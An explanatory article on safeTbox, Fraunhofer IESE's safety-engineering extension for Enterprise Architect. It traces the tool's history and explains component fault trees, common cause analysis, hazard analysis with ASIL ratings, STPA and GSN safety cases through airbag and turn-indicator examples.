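# safeTbox: Fraunhofer IESE's tool for model-based safety engineering

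## What safeTbox is and how it developed

safeTbox is a program for safety engineering: the work of finding out how a technical system could hurt people, and of showing that it is unlikely to. The Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE), a research institute in Kaiserslautern, Germany, develops it as an extension of Enterprise Architect, a general-purpose modelling program from the company Sparx Systems. Engineers use Enterprise Architect to draw a system's components and the connections between them. safeTbox adds diagrams, tables and calculations for safety work, and stores them in the same model as the design.

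It helps to have them in one model because safety standards call for several analyses that depend on each other. IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, and ISO 26262 is its counterpart for road vehicles. Railway software, farm machinery and machine controls have their own standards. A car's airbag illustrates the main analyses. It can fail by staying folded in a crash or by deploying when there is no crash. Engineers generally treat unwanted deployment as worse, because its force can injure the driver or cause an accident.

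Work starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers list how the system could harm people and in which situations, for example "airbag deploys at motorway speed". They rate how badly people would be hurt, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could still control the car. ISO 26262 combines these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for hazards with the least demanding safety requirements to D for those with the most demanding.

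A fault tree then traces one such event, the top event, back to its causes. Under "airbag deploys without a crash", an OR gate might join a false signal from the crash sensor, a fault in the controller and a short circuit in the firing line, any one of which is enough to cause the deployment. An AND gate would require all the events below it to occur together.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, using a table that starts with the ways a part can fail and traces their effects. For example, the airbag stays folded if the crash sensor sends no signal, and fires if the sensor sends a false one. The safety case is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It cites the other analyses and the test results as evidence.

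Suppose the designers add a second crash sensor, and the controller fires only when both sensors report a crash. The hazard is the same, so the HARA can stay mostly unchanged. In the fault tree, the single false signal becomes an AND gate over two false signals. The opposite failure, in which the airbag stays folded in a crash, becomes more likely because either sensor can now cause it, and its fault tree has to change too. The FMEA needs new rows, and the safety case cites a fault tree that no longer matches the car. If these documents are in separate files, somebody has to remember to make every change.

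According to Fraunhofer IESE's product page, *safeTbox*, engineers do this work mainly in tools such as Word and Excel, and as systems grow more complex they can no longer keep the files maintainable or trace one item to another. *I-safE* (Antonino, Velasco Moncada and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem and adds that the existing computer-aided safety techniques ran in a range of tools that were not really compatible with each other or with ordinary engineering tools. Both accounts come from people who build the software, and neither is a survey of practice, so they are better evidence of what the makers set out to fix than of how common the problems are.

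They address this by attaching the failure models directly to the parts of the design. Users can follow links between elements, check whether the interfaces of linked elements still agree, and edit or export the elements as tables. Fraunhofer IESE acknowledges that safeTbox requires Enterprise Architect, another company's commercial software. Users keep all of Enterprise Architect's features. The safeTbox website provides a free test licence for the extension.

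### UWG and ESSaRel, the standalone programs

Fraunhofer IESE had been building safety tools for a long time before it built safeTbox. The fullest account is its blog post *The History of safeTbox and the safeTbox Team*, which gives few years and dates most events by counting back from the time of writing. The post was published on 23 August 2017 and mentions "well over 15 years" of tool development, so that work must have begun before the late summer of 2002.

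The first program was called Safety and Reliability Analysis Tool UWG and supported fault tree analysis. Fraunhofer IESE traces it to Peter Liggesmeyer, a professor of computer science. By the time of a 2003 workshop in Canberra, it was called UWG3. At that workshop, Kaiser, Liggesmeyer and Mackel (2004), in *A New Component Concept for Fault Trees*, proposed the component fault tree, on which most of the later tools are based. Engineers could already divide a large fault tree into modules, but these followed the way failures influence one another and did not necessarily match the parts of the machine. In a component fault tree, each technical component has its own small fault tree, with ports through which failures enter and leave.

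Kaiser and colleagues tried out this new way of drawing fault trees in UWG3, a Windows program that stored components in libraries, in an exchangeable XML format, so that different people could develop them separately and reuse them. From a few case studies, they reported clearer models and the same results as traditional fault tree analysis. The matching results matter because a method that changed the calculated answer would have been of no use to anyone who had to satisfy a standard.

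According to the institute, a collaboration with Siemens led to the next program, the Embedded Systems Safety and Reliability Analyzer (ESSaRel), about five years after UWG began, which would be in the mid-2000s. The papers roughly support this date. Kaiser, Gramlich and Förster (2007), in *State/event fault trees*, still called ESSaRel "our tool project", and one of its developers, Santiago Velasco, started work only in 2008. The evidence for Siemens's part is the institute's own account, while Steiner, Keller and Liggesmeyer, in *Modeling the Effects of Software on Safety and Reliability in Complex Embedded Systems*, credit the program to the Technical University of Kaiserslautern and IESE. Siemens was still interested in the method in 2019, when its slides presented component fault trees as a way to compose and reuse failure models.

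### State/event fault trees

ESSaRel's most distinctive addition was a kind of fault tree for failures that depend on order and timing. An ordinary fault tree records which events have to combine, but not when they happen. That is usually enough for two broken wires, but software responds to an input differently depending on its state. For example, if a fire alarm restarts after a fault, a fire during the restart goes undetected, while the same fire a few minutes later sets off the alarm. An AND gate gives the same result in both cases because "fire" and "restart" occur in each.

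Kaiser addressed this problem in a 2006 doctoral thesis at Kaiserslautern, *State event fault trees*, and the 2007 paper set out the method with a fire alarm as its case study. Like an ordinary fault tree, a state/event fault tree shows how causes lead to effects, but it distinguishes states from events. A state lasts for some time, and each component is in exactly one state at any moment. An event has no duration and can move a component from one state to another. Some events occur at random at a constant average rate, as many hardware failures do. Others follow after a fixed delay, like a timer running out, or are triggered by another event. The method also adds new gates. A History-AND gate records that an event has happened, and a Priority-AND gate also records whether the events came in a given order.

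The extra expressiveness makes the probability of the top event harder to calculate. In an ordinary fault tree, it can be calculated from the combinations of basic events that cause the top event. Here it depends on how the whole system moves between states over time, so Kaiser, Gramlich and Förster translated the model into a deterministic and stochastic Petri net. A Petri net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move tokens between places. In this variety, each transition waits for a fixed or random time before it fires.

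Steiner and colleagues show the procedure on RAVON, a 750 kg off-road robot at Kaiserslautern. ESSaRel turns every state into a place and every event into a transition, and puts a token in the place for the starting state. It replaces each gate with a ready-made piece of net. A separate program, TimeNET, then calculates the probability that each place holds a token, meaning that the component is in that state.

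One of the robot's components is an emergency stop with two states, "output velocity OK" and "output velocity too high". The event that takes it into the bad state has a rate λ of 1 per second, and the event that brings it back has a rate μ of 5 per second. In the long run, such a component taken by itself spends this share of its time in the bad state:

$$P(\text{too high}) = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu} = \frac{1}{1+5} \approx 0.17$$

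Steiner and colleagues chose the rates arbitrarily for the example, so we can't learn anything about the robot from the figure, but it does show what sort of answer the method gives. The example also suggests why larger models become a problem. With two states per component, 20 components allow 2^20 combinations, about a million, and the calculation may have to deal with a large share of them.

Practitioners make little use of state/event fault trees, according to *Empirical Evaluation of State Event Fault Tree and Fault Tree combined with Markov Chains*, a report from Kaiserslautern. Research on the method continued at the university, where a 2017 doctoral thesis, *Qualitative reliability analysis of software-controlled systems using state/event fault trees*, added qualitative techniques to the numerical ones. But the method seems to have been dropped from the main line of tools. The makers'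 lists of techniques for safeTbox's direct predecessor and for safeTbox 3.3 do not include it, though those lists may not be complete.

### The move into design tools

UWG and ESSaRel were standalone programs. Engineers could define and analyse failure models in them, but the design was in a separate tool, usually one for UML or SysML, the standard graphical languages for describing software and systems. Component fault trees made this separation more awkward because they are meant to follow the structure of the design. Users had to draw that structure again in the standalone program and keep the copy up to date by hand.

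Adler, Domis and colleagues (2010) at IESE worked on the technical side of closing this gap by showing how to build component fault trees into UML, partly through profiles, UML's own mechanism for adding specialised kinds of element. Around the same period, the institute began to extend existing modelling tools with fault tree analysis. MagicDraw is the only one named in the institute's history, which gives no start date for that work. The work was probably still under way in the second half of 2012, because Tewanima Löwe, one of the developers who contributed to the MagicDraw version, joined in August of that year.

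Fraunhofer IESE says it began working with Enterprise Architect in 2013, on what was first called I-SafE. It does not explain why it chose a second host program, and it describes the Enterprise Architect work as an addition, so this may not have been a switch. In 2017 the team was still offering to build tools on either program.

A nearly independent source supports the 2013 date. *Eine industrielle Fallstudie zur teilautomatischen Erzeugung von Komponentenfehlerbäumen aus Simulink-Modellen*, by Buono, Ramich and colleagues, cites a 2013 master's thesis by Jan Reich on the design and development of a safety modelling tool based on Enterprise Architect. They worked at Berner & Mattner, an engineering company in Berlin, but one of them was Bernhard Kaiser, the first author of the component fault tree paper. They also mention two results of Reich's thesis, a common data model for different safety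 analysis techniques and a layer for exchanging data with Enterprise Architect, the second of which also drew on earlier IESE work. Their own contribution was an import function for designs drawn in Simulink, another widely used engineering tool. Their need for this function points to a limit of the extension approach, which removes the second drawing only for people who already design in the host program.

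I-SafE had a broader scope than its predecessors. In *Integrated Model-based Safety Engineering with I-SafE*, Antonino, Velasco Moncada and colleagues describe support for component fault trees, FMEA tables and Markov chains (models of random movement between states), all attached to elements of the architecture. Users could also link written safety requirements to the failure models and the design. One reason the paper gives for these links is that they save work. Engineers often derive safety requirements from an analysis of the architecture and then have to assign them to parts of that same architecture, so every inconsistency between the two adds work when something changes.

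### The developers and the releases

By August 2017 the program had its present name, and the team had spent more than a year consolidating and revising the code. Fraunhofer IESE called the result the most usable and stable tool its department had ever had. The comparison was with the institute's own earlier programs, some of which began as research prototypes.

Velasco and Reich led the development. Velasco, who signs his papers David Santiago Velasco Moncada, had worked on ESSaRel and on both the MagicDraw and the Enterprise Architect versions, first as a student and from October 2011 as a member of the institute. He later coordinated the development of safeTbox. Reich was responsible for the software architecture and became a full-time researcher in February 2017. The four other developers in 2017 were all students, and three of them had joined that year. Pablo Oliveira Antonino, who is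 listed first on the I-SafE papers, had been at IESE since 2009 and worked on the architecture of dependable systems.

Fraunhofer IESE announced version 3.0 two years later, in *safeTbox™ V3.0* (9 August 2019). The release added a template for hazard analysis and risk assessment under ISO 26262, the first step in the safety process. Users could now also make separate diagrams of the same component for different hazards or product variants, and fault tree calculations could account for common cause failures, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts. A smaller addition was a function that exports selected model elements to Excel.

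Version 3.3, which the institute announced on 30 January 2024, looks more like maintenance. Fraunhofer IESE's *safeTbox™ V3.3* (2024) lists automatic identifiers, quicker ways to create ports and copy components, and exponential notation for failure rates, which can be as small as one in a hundred million hours. It also mentions a tutorial for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe control actions, including those that occur when no part has failed. The list also includes compatibility with Enterprise Architect 15 and above, which is work an extension's developers have to do whenever the host program changes.

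Version 3.3 may be older than that announcement. The post's banner image has "V3.3" in its file name and is stored in a folder for uploads from November 2021. Version 3.3 appears to be the latest release the institute has announced, so the newest public version could date from 2021 or 2024.

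## How safeTbox models and calculates failures

Most of the failure analysis in safeTbox uses component fault trees (CFTs), which Kaiser and colleagues first tried in UWG3. Each component has its own small tree, and these trees join along the connections already in the design.

### One fault tree per component

Components in the architecture model receive and send signals, power or anything else through ports. A component's fault tree attaches failure modes to these ports. An output failure mode is a way the component's output can be wrong, such as a crash signal when there is no crash. An input failure mode is a failure that arrives from another component. Basic events are faults that begin inside the component. AND and OR gates define which combinations of basic events and input failure modes produce each output failure mode.

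The airbag with two crash sensors makes a small example, leaving out the firing line. Engineers would model unwanted deployment like this:

1. They define a component type, "crash sensor", with one output port. Its fault tree has one basic event, an internal fault, which leads directly to the output failure mode "false crash signal".
2. They define the controller, which has two input ports and one output port. An AND gate joins the false crash signals from the two inputs. An OR gate joins that result with the controller's own internal fault, and leads to the output failure mode "false firing command".
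3. In the model of the whole system, they place two instances of the sensor and one of the controller, and connect the ports as in the design. The false firing command leads to the top event, "airbag deploys without a crash".

The car has two sensors, but the engineers draw the sensor's fault tree only once, and any correction to it applies to both instances. Each instance still has its own basic event, so one sensor can fail while the other works. *Combination of Component Fault Trees and Markov Chains* (Zeller and Montrone, 2021) adds that each component has its own name space, so two components can both contain an event called "E1".

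Mathematically, each module is a Boolean function, a rule that takes true-or-false inputs and gives a true-or-false output. Write $x$ for the sensor's internal fault, $k$ for the controller's, and $i_1$ and $i_2$ for the false signals arriving at the controller. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the two modules are

$$f_{\text{sensor}}(x) = x, \qquad f_{\text{controller}}(i_1, i_2, k) = (i_1 \land i_2) \lor k$$

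Connecting the ports means substituting the output of one function for the input of the next. With two sensor instances, the top event is

$$T = (x_1 \land x_2) \lor k$$

The ports have dropped out, leaving the formula of an ordinary fault tree. *Verification of Component Fault Trees Using Error Effect Simulations* (2021) states that removing the input and output failure modes from any CFT leaves a classic fault tree. Both kinds therefore give the same results, and a CFT can't express anything that a classic tree can't, such as the order in which two faults happen. The advantage of a CFT is that it is easier to draw, review and maintain.

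Those advantages may be lost when a CFT is converted to a classic fault tree. Höfig, Joanni and colleagues (2021) point out in *Model-based Reliability and Safety* that authorities that approve a system may still want a classic fault tree. The group, from Siemens and Bosch, generated one from the CFT of an anonymised control system with two redundant channels. The result was logically identical to the classic tree for the same system but hard to follow.

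CFTs also treat shared parts differently. Zeller and Montrone describe a controller with two processors and one power supply, which fails only if both of its batteries fail. The controller is unavailable if both processors are down, and each processor goes down through its own fault ($e_1$ or $e_2$) or through loss of power ($p$):

$$(e_1 \lor p) \land (e_2 \lor p) = p \lor (e_1 \land e_2)$$

A traditional fault tree would show the loss of power twice, and the analyst would have to mark both entries as the same event. A CFT shows one power supply with a line to each processor. The diagram is then not strictly a tree, because two branches lead back to the same cause, but this makes it harder to count one power supply as two independent ones. That mistake would make the controller look much safer than it is.

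### From the formula to a probability

A cut set is any combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is needed. The formula for the airbag gives two minimal cut sets, {$k$} and {$x_1$, $x_2$}. A controller fault together with one sensor fault would also deploy the airbag, but that combination is not minimal because the sensor fault isn't needed. Even without any numbers, the minimal cut sets show that one fault in the controller is enough to deploy the airbag, whereas a fault in one sensor is not.

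Suppose, purely for illustration, that each sensor has a probability of 0.001 of sending a false signal during the period of interest, and the controller has a probability of 0.00001 of firing by itself. If the faults are independent, the probability that both sensors fail is 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. Adding the two cut sets and subtracting the overlap gives

$$P(T) = 0.00001 + 0.000001 - 0.00001 \times 0.000001 \approx 0.000011$$

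The overlap is so small that analysts often leave it out. A real system can have far too many cut sets to list and add up by hand. Kaiser and colleagues note that known algorithms for ordinary fault trees, including those based on binary decision diagrams, still work on CFTs. These diagrams split the calculation on one event at a time. In the example, the controller either fails, which is enough to cause the hazard, or works, in which case both sensors have to fail. That gives 0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.000001, the same answer without a separate correction for the overlap.

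Engineers usually start from failure rates instead of probabilities. A part that fails on average once in ten million hours has a probability of about 0.001 of failing within 10,000 hours. safeTbox uses such figures to calculate the system's unavailability, the probability that it is in a failed state at a given moment. It also calculates the importance of each cut set, which is usually its share of the total probability. In the example, the controller accounts for 91% of the total and the pair of sensors for 9%, so better sensors would make little difference.

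In 2020, safeTbox's developers wrote that no other commercial tool properly supported CFTs. That may be changing, as Ansys' documentation for medini analyze, a competing safety program, now includes a chapter called *Component Fault Trees (CFT)*. Users must enable the feature as a beta function, and according to the chapter, the feature's cut set calculations are not yet fully qualified.

### Common causes

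The sensor result holds only if the two faults are independent. But the sensors are the same type of part, perhaps from the same batch, and the same vibration, heat or faulty calibration could make both send false signals. This is easy to overlook because reusable modules let engineers add a second sensor quickly. Höfig and colleagues recommend starting a redundant design by doubling the component's fault tree, but warn against doing so without a precise analysis of common causes.

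The beta factor method is a simple way to quantify common-cause failures. It assigns a fraction β of a component's failure rate to a common cause and the rest to independent faults, as ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains. If β is 10% and is applied directly to the illustrative probabilities, each sensor has an independent fault with probability 0.0009, and a shared cause, $z$, disables both sensors with probability 0.0001.

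PTC's *Common Cause Analysis* shows how this enters the fault tree: an OR gate over the independent event and the shared event replaces each original basic event. For the airbag, this gives

$$T = \big((x_1 \lor z) \land (x_2 \lor z)\big) \lor k = z \lor (x_1 \land x_2) \lor k$$

The sensors are now in the same position as the two processors with one power supply. There is a new minimal cut set, {$z$}, which contains only one event, and it dominates the result:

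| Minimal cut set | Independent sensors | 10% from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Controller fault | 0.00001 (91%) | 0.00001 (9%) |
| Separate faults in both sensors | 0.000001 (9%) | 0.00000081 (0.7%) |
| Shared cause in both sensors | none | 0.0001 (90%) |
| Total, rounded | 0.000011 | 0.00011 |

Each sensor is as reliable as before, but the hazard is now ten times as likely. Improving the controller would now achieve little, so it makes sense to work on the sensors instead, for instance by using two different types.

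Version 3.0 of safeTbox added common cause analysis. According to Fraunhofer IESE, it works for ordinary fault trees as well as CFTs, and affects both the cut sets and the calculated probabilities. In a CFT, a sensor's basic event belongs to its type, while a common cause affects particular instances. A car might have four sensors of one type, two at the front and two at the sides, and a flood in the front compartment would disable only the front pair. safeTbox therefore lets users define common cause models for specific instances. These models can cover redundant parts of different types as well as identical ones.

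Fraunhofer IESE does not name the mathematical model that the program uses. PTC lists four popular ones: the beta factor, the multiple Greek letter model, the alpha model and the beta binomial failure rate model. The program probably supports the beta factor. According to a literature review co-written by Punnekkat of Mälardalen University in Sweden, the beta factor has become the de facto standard because IEC 61508 considers it.

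The choice between the basic beta factor and the alpha model hardly matters with only two sensors, because any shared cause disables both. It matters more with three. Suppose the airbag fires only when all three sensors report a crash. The basic beta factor assumes that a shared cause disables all three, so adding the third sensor leaves the total failure probability at about 0.00011. The alpha model also allows causes that disable only two. If such causes made up half of each sensor's shared failure probability, the total would fall to about 0.00006. Anyone using safeTbox for a system with three or more redundant parts would need to know which assumption it makes.

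### Several hazards in one model

The airbag's second hazard is that it fails to deploy in a crash. This hazard needs different failure modes, in which the sensor sends no signal or the controller sends no firing command. One missing signal is now enough to cause the failure, so the controller's logic uses an OR gate instead of the AND gate. In an ordinary CFT, both sets of failure modes and gates go into the same diagrams. safeTbox's developers describe a real project with only five hazards where the diagram was so crowded that nobody could tell which parts belonged to which hazard.

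Engineers could keep the diagram small by using more general failure modes, but these can hide differences in how serious a failure is. The developers describe a car in which one distance sensor serves both the adaptive cruise control and the parking assistant. A single failure mode, "wrong distance", would cover both. But the cruise control typically works only above 30 km/h, where a collision is likely to be much worse than one during parking, and the two functions would generally have different ASILs. Splitting the failure mode to show this difference adds more ports and lines to a diagram that was already hard to read.

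The developers address this with the realization view, a diagram that shows only part of a component's fault tree. The component still has one fault tree that covers all its hazards, but engineers can make a separate view for each hazard. For the airbag controller, the view for unwanted deployment would show the AND gate and the false signals, while the other view would show the OR gate and the missing signals. The developers recommend taking the hazards from the hazard analysis and risk assessment one at a time and working backwards from the actuators to the sensors, making or reusing a view for each component on the way.

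Each component instance has a preferred realization view, a setting that determines which failure modes it shows from outside. Two instances of the same sensor type can therefore show different failure modes in different diagrams. The sensor has only a "false signal" output in the view for unwanted deployment and only a "no signal" output in the other view.

To reduce the work of creating more views, safeTbox can copy a view in two ways. A shallow clone is a new diagram of the same model elements, which is useful when the second view should only hide some of them. A deep clone creates new elements in the same layout, so engineers can change the logic for the second hazard without changing it for the first. A deep clone copies only one level, and the component instances inside it still refer to their old views until somebody assigns new ones.

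Another function keeps the ports consistent. If an engineer adds a port to one of a component's realization views, safeTbox adds it to every instance that uses the view and to the associated views of its fault tree. A dialog shows which diagrams a change will affect. The function helps engineers argue that they have considered every input and output of a component.

safeTbox has no such check for whole components. The developers chose not to require every component of the design to appear in the fault analysis, because engineers often leave out parts that play no role in the hazard, such as the seat heating in an analysis of the airbag. As a result, the diagram doesn't show whether somebody forgot a missing component or left it out for a good reason, and an assessor would need a written explanation to know which.

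With separate views, users also lose the single picture of how all the components contribute to all the hazards. The developers acknowledge this but consider it minor, because software could generate a combined view from the separate ones. In 2020, they were planning such a function and expected layout to be the hard part.

It may matter more than they suggest, because an engineer who looks only at the view for unwanted deployment sees the second crash sensor as an improvement and misses its drawback in the other view. Reviewing every hazard after each change would catch this, but only if the engineer remembers to do it.

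A component instance normally looks like a closed box with failure modes at its edges. To see the gates and basic events inside, a reviewer has to open another diagram and loses sight of the surrounding system. *Interactive information zoom on Component Fault Trees* (Velasco Moncada, Reich and Tchangou, 2018) presented information zoom, a safeTbox extension that shows this hidden content to system-level reviewers. Two years later, the developers still called it an initial prototype. The announcement of version 3.3 mentions "Component Fault Trees Visualization" without explaining it, so it is unclear whether information zoom became part of the regular product.

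### FMEA and Markov chains

safeTbox developed from I-SafE, which supported FMEA tables and Markov chains as well as CFTs. Antonino and colleagues illustrated I-SafE's FMEA function with the pedal sensor of a fictitious electric drive. They used interface-focused FMEA, which examines the failures visible at a component's outputs and records the internal faults and incoming failures that cause them. For the airbag controller, one row would list "false firing command" with its causes, an internal fault or false signals from both sensors. The controller's fault tree contains the same information.

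Antonino and colleagues mention Markov chains only in passing. These can represent the order of failures, which a CFT cannot. Zeller and Montrone, both at Siemens, show what a combination of the two methods could look like. In their example, a component first moves from its normal state to a weakened one at a rate of 10⁻⁵, and an incoming failure then takes it from the weakened state to an error state at a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷. If these are rates per hour, the average waits are 100,000 hours and about 1.67 million hours. The component therefore reaches the error state at a rate of

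$$\frac{1}{100{,}000 + 1{,}666{,}667} \approx 5.7 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

A CFT can use this result like any other failure rate, so only the components whose behaviour depends on their state need a Markov chain. The probability can be calculated only if each common cause feeds into a single Markov chain and that chain captures the cause's whole influence on the top event. This restriction particularly affects redundant systems. Zeller and Montrone present the method as a research proposal, not as a function of safeTbox.

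It is doubtful whether the current safeTbox still has FMEA or Markov chains. Fraunhofer IESE lists hazard and risk assessment, CFTs, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis and Goal Structuring Notation, a graphical notation for safety cases, for version 3.3. The institute's product page mentions neither FMEA nor Markov chains. *Safe-TBox*, a description on the website of Sparx Systems, the company behind Enterprise Architect, refers only to "failure analysis" in general.

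None of these descriptions is presented as complete, so the functions may still exist. The team may also have removed them during the code revision that was still under way in August 2017. The hazard assessment template includes a related step, in which users apply guide words such as "omission" to a function and record the effects, but this covers functions at a high level and does not replace an FMEA of individual parts. A company that needs FMEA tables should check for them with the free test licence before buying the program. If they are missing, its engineers would have to keep the tables in another tool and update them by hand after every design change.

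## From hazard analysis to safety case in one model

A fault tree starts from a top event. In safeTbox, users choose these events in the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which also determines how strict the later work must be. One of the developers' examples, a car's direction indicators, is simple enough to follow all the way to the safety case. The driver moves a lever to the left or right. A light control module reads its position, makes the lamps on that side flash, and confirms this with a dashboard lamp and a ticking sound.

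### From a function to a safety goal

The HARA template that Fraunhofer IESE added in version 3.0 begins with a function, such as "activate direction lights", and a list of guide words that users can change. Users apply the guide words to consider what happens if the lamps stay dark ("omission") or flash when nobody has moved the lever ("commission"). They write down the effect and, if they decide it is safety-critical, define a hazard.

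The developers list three hazards for the indicators: they flash on the wrong side, they fail to flash, or they flash unprompted, in each case without feedback that would alert the driver. In the first case, the driver signals left and the right-hand lamps flash, but the dashboard shows left. The driver can't notice the error, and other drivers will probably misread what the car is about to do.

Users combine a hazard with a situation to form a hazardous event. They build situations from groups they define, such as a location group with "motorway, over 100 km/h" and "city, 50 km/h", and the template separates driving from standing. Wrong-side flashing could cause a crash during a motorway lane change but is unlikely to hurt anyone when the car is parked. Users also record the expected outcome and how often the situation arises or how long it lasts.

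The ratings come next. A glossary by the software company itemis gives the scales: S0 to S3 for severity, E0 to E4 for exposure (how common the situation is) and C0 to C3 for controllability, with higher numbers for worse cases. ISO 26262 assigns a fixed result to each combination. For S3, which covers life-threatening and fatal injuries, the results are:

| Exposure | C1 (easiest to control) | C2 | C3 (hardest to control) |
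|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (rarest) | QM | QM | ASIL A |
| E2 | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B |
| E3 | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C |
| E4 (most common) | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |

QM stands for quality management and means that ordinary quality procedures are enough. Suppose a team rates the lane change S3 because a collision at that speed can kill, E4 because people change lanes on almost every motorway trip, and C2 because most surrounding drivers could still brake or swerve. The result is ASIL C. If the team judged the situation less common and chose E3, the result would be ASIL B. As long as no rating is zero, adding the three numbers gives the same result as the standard table. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

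safeTbox computes the level, but people supply the ratings. Automation prevents slips in reading the table, which was never the difficult part. Engineers can disagree about the ratings themselves. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, assembled 3,000 cases from industrial HARAs and had two functional-safety engineers review each one independently. The two agreed on about 90% of the entries. They were checking existing entries, so engineers who started from a blank form might well agree less often.

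Exposure also depends on how finely a team divides up the situations. "Changing lanes on a motorway" is common, but adding "at night in heavy rain beside a motorcycle" makes the situation rare, which lowers its exposure rating and possibly its ASIL, although the danger is at least as great. ISO 26262 warns against lowering the ASIL in this way. A team can easily do it by accident in a template with freely defined situation groups, so a reviewer has to look out for it.

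Finally, users write a safety goal, the top-level requirement that should prevent the hazardous event. The goal inherits the event's ASIL. For the indicators, the goal might be "the car must not signal the opposite direction without alerting the driver", with ASIL C. Users can also record the assumptions behind a rating, for example that following drivers keep a normal distance.

### Unsafe control without a broken part

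A component fault tree would trace the wrong signal back to faults such as a misread lever position. But indicators can also flash on the wrong side when every part works. Suppose the lever springs back to the middle. A tap to the right cancels a left signal if one is on, and otherwise starts three flashes to the right. The left signal switches itself off as the steering wheel straightens. A moment later the driver, who hasn't noticed, taps right to cancel it, and the car signals right. An analyst who thought of this could add it to a fault tree, but searching through each component's failure modes is unlikely to reveal it. Abdulkhaleq writes in a dissertation on software safety that fault trees and similar traditional techniques focus on component failures, not on failures in how components interact.

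Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from those interactions. It treats the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. Fraunhofer IESE's *safeTbox STPA modeling tool*, a post from July 2024, describes four steps in the program's STPA Manager:

1. **Purpose.** Analysts record the system boundary, the stakeholders' objectives and their assumptions. For the indicators, the boundary should include the driver.
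2. **Control structure.** They draw who controls what and which feedback comes back. The driver commands the module through the lever, the module commands the lamps, and the dashboard informs the driver.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** Guide words help them find commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, and they link these to hazards. One example is "the driver taps right after the left signal has ended".
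4. **Causal scenarios.** They work out why this could happen. Perhaps the driver didn't hear the ticking stop, or didn't know that the tap has two meanings. The editor shows the control structure, the unsafe actions and the related requirements together.

The designers would have to change the behaviour, for instance by making the module ignore taps for a second after a signal ends, because more reliable parts would not help here.

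STPA does not produce probabilities, so a team that needs them still needs the fault tree. Fraunhofer IESE presents STPA as part of the same process and recommends it for both functional safety and "safety of the intended functionality". The latter is the subject of ISO 21448 and concerns dangers from systems that work as designed. Users can apply the same editors to security.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports that few other tools support STPA. One that it names is a plugin from the University of Stuttgart. Researchers demonstrated the plugin in a case study involving BMW and later extended it with a model checker that verifies software against the STPA results. Fraunhofer IESE's post doesn't describe an equivalent verification step in safeTbox.

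### Safety concepts and safety cases

A safety goal states what must not happen, and a safety concept describes how the design will prevent it. *Improving Consistency Checks between Safety Concepts and View-based Architecture Design* (Antonino and Trapp, 2014) defines safety concepts as requirements that strongly emphasize the architectural elements that make up the safety measures. ISO 26262 requires a functional safety concept, which assigns measures to parts of the system, and a technical safety concept, which specifies how to implement them.

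The developers' indicator system already contains such a measure. The module detects which lamps are active and compares them with the lever position. If the lever points left and the right-hand lamps are on, both dashboard lamps flash and the ticking sounds at twice the usual rate. This would be a functional safety requirement. A technical one might specify which circuit measures the lamp current and how soon the warning must begin. The hazard now occurs only if the wrong lamps light up and the warning also fails. But both functions run in the light control module, so a single fault there might cause both failures, and the team would have to include that common cause in the fault tree.

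The safety case then has to persuade an assessor. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the top goal might be "the direction indicators are acceptably safe". A strategy below it, "argue over every hazard in the HARA", leads to one goal per hazard. Two further goals could support the goal for wrong-side flashing. The first is that the warning works, with a test report as evidence. The second is that undetected wrong-side flashing is sufficiently rare, with the fault tree result as evidence.

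According to Fraunhofer IESE's *GSN with safeTbox* (October 2024), users can divide a large system's argument into modules and reuse them in other projects. fortiss' *ExplicitCase Assurance Case Editor*, the manual for another tool, explains how GSN connects such modules. An "away goal" in one module represents a claim supported in another. The argument for the warning function could therefore serve all three indicator hazards. Reuse in a different car is riskier because the argument may depend on conditions that no longer hold. If the new car can tow a trailer, for example, the warning function would also have to monitor the trailer's lamps.

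Ioannis Sorokos of Fraunhofer IESE wrote in an undated comment on the Safety-Critical Systems Club website that safeTbox had supported version 2 of GSN for years. It also supports version 3's assurance claim points, which mark places in an argument where authors can explain why a step deserves confidence. Sorokos mentioned a planned release with import and export in SACM, a standard format for safety cases, which would make it easier to move an argument to another program.

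Users can link an argument to the design, the faults, the safety requirements and the test evidence, which Fraunhofer IESE names as a main advantage over drawing the argument in a program such as Visio. safeTbox generates some of these links semi-automatically. Fraunhofer IESE says the table view has also had a column of linked elements since version 3.3. If the designers move the warning function to another controller, an engineer can look up which claims depend on it. The published descriptions don't mention an automatic warning when the evidence behind a claim changes, so engineers probably still have to follow the links themselves. In 2024, the institute's topics for future research included cooperation between teams on one consistent safety case.

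The links also can't show whether the evidence supports the claim. GSN elements are ordinary text. As Cârlan and Ratiu (2020) point out in *FASTEN.Safe*, people therefore have to check the arguments by hand, which is slow and error-prone. Their research tool adds more formal building blocks to GSN to allow some automatic checking.

### What the program can check

I-SafE, the predecessor of safeTbox, automated some checks. Its team had good reason to concentrate on requirements. Antonino and Trapp cite a review by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents, 44% of which were caused primarily by inadequate specification. They also cite research showing that companies commonly create trace links just before certification, too late to help with the design.

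I-SafE made it easier to create links early. When an engineer typed a requirement, the program suggested elements with similar names from the architecture and the failure models. Clicking on a finished requirement opened the relevant diagram and highlighted the element it referred to. Antonino and colleagues describe three completeness checks on top of this:

- Every safety requirement addresses a failure in at least one failure model.
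- Every failure model describes failures of at least one safety-critical part of the architecture.
- Every safety requirement refers to at least one safety-critical part of the architecture.

With $R$ for the set of requirements and $F$ for the set of modelled failures, the first check is

$$\forall r \in R\ \ \exists f \in F:\ r \text{ addresses } f$$

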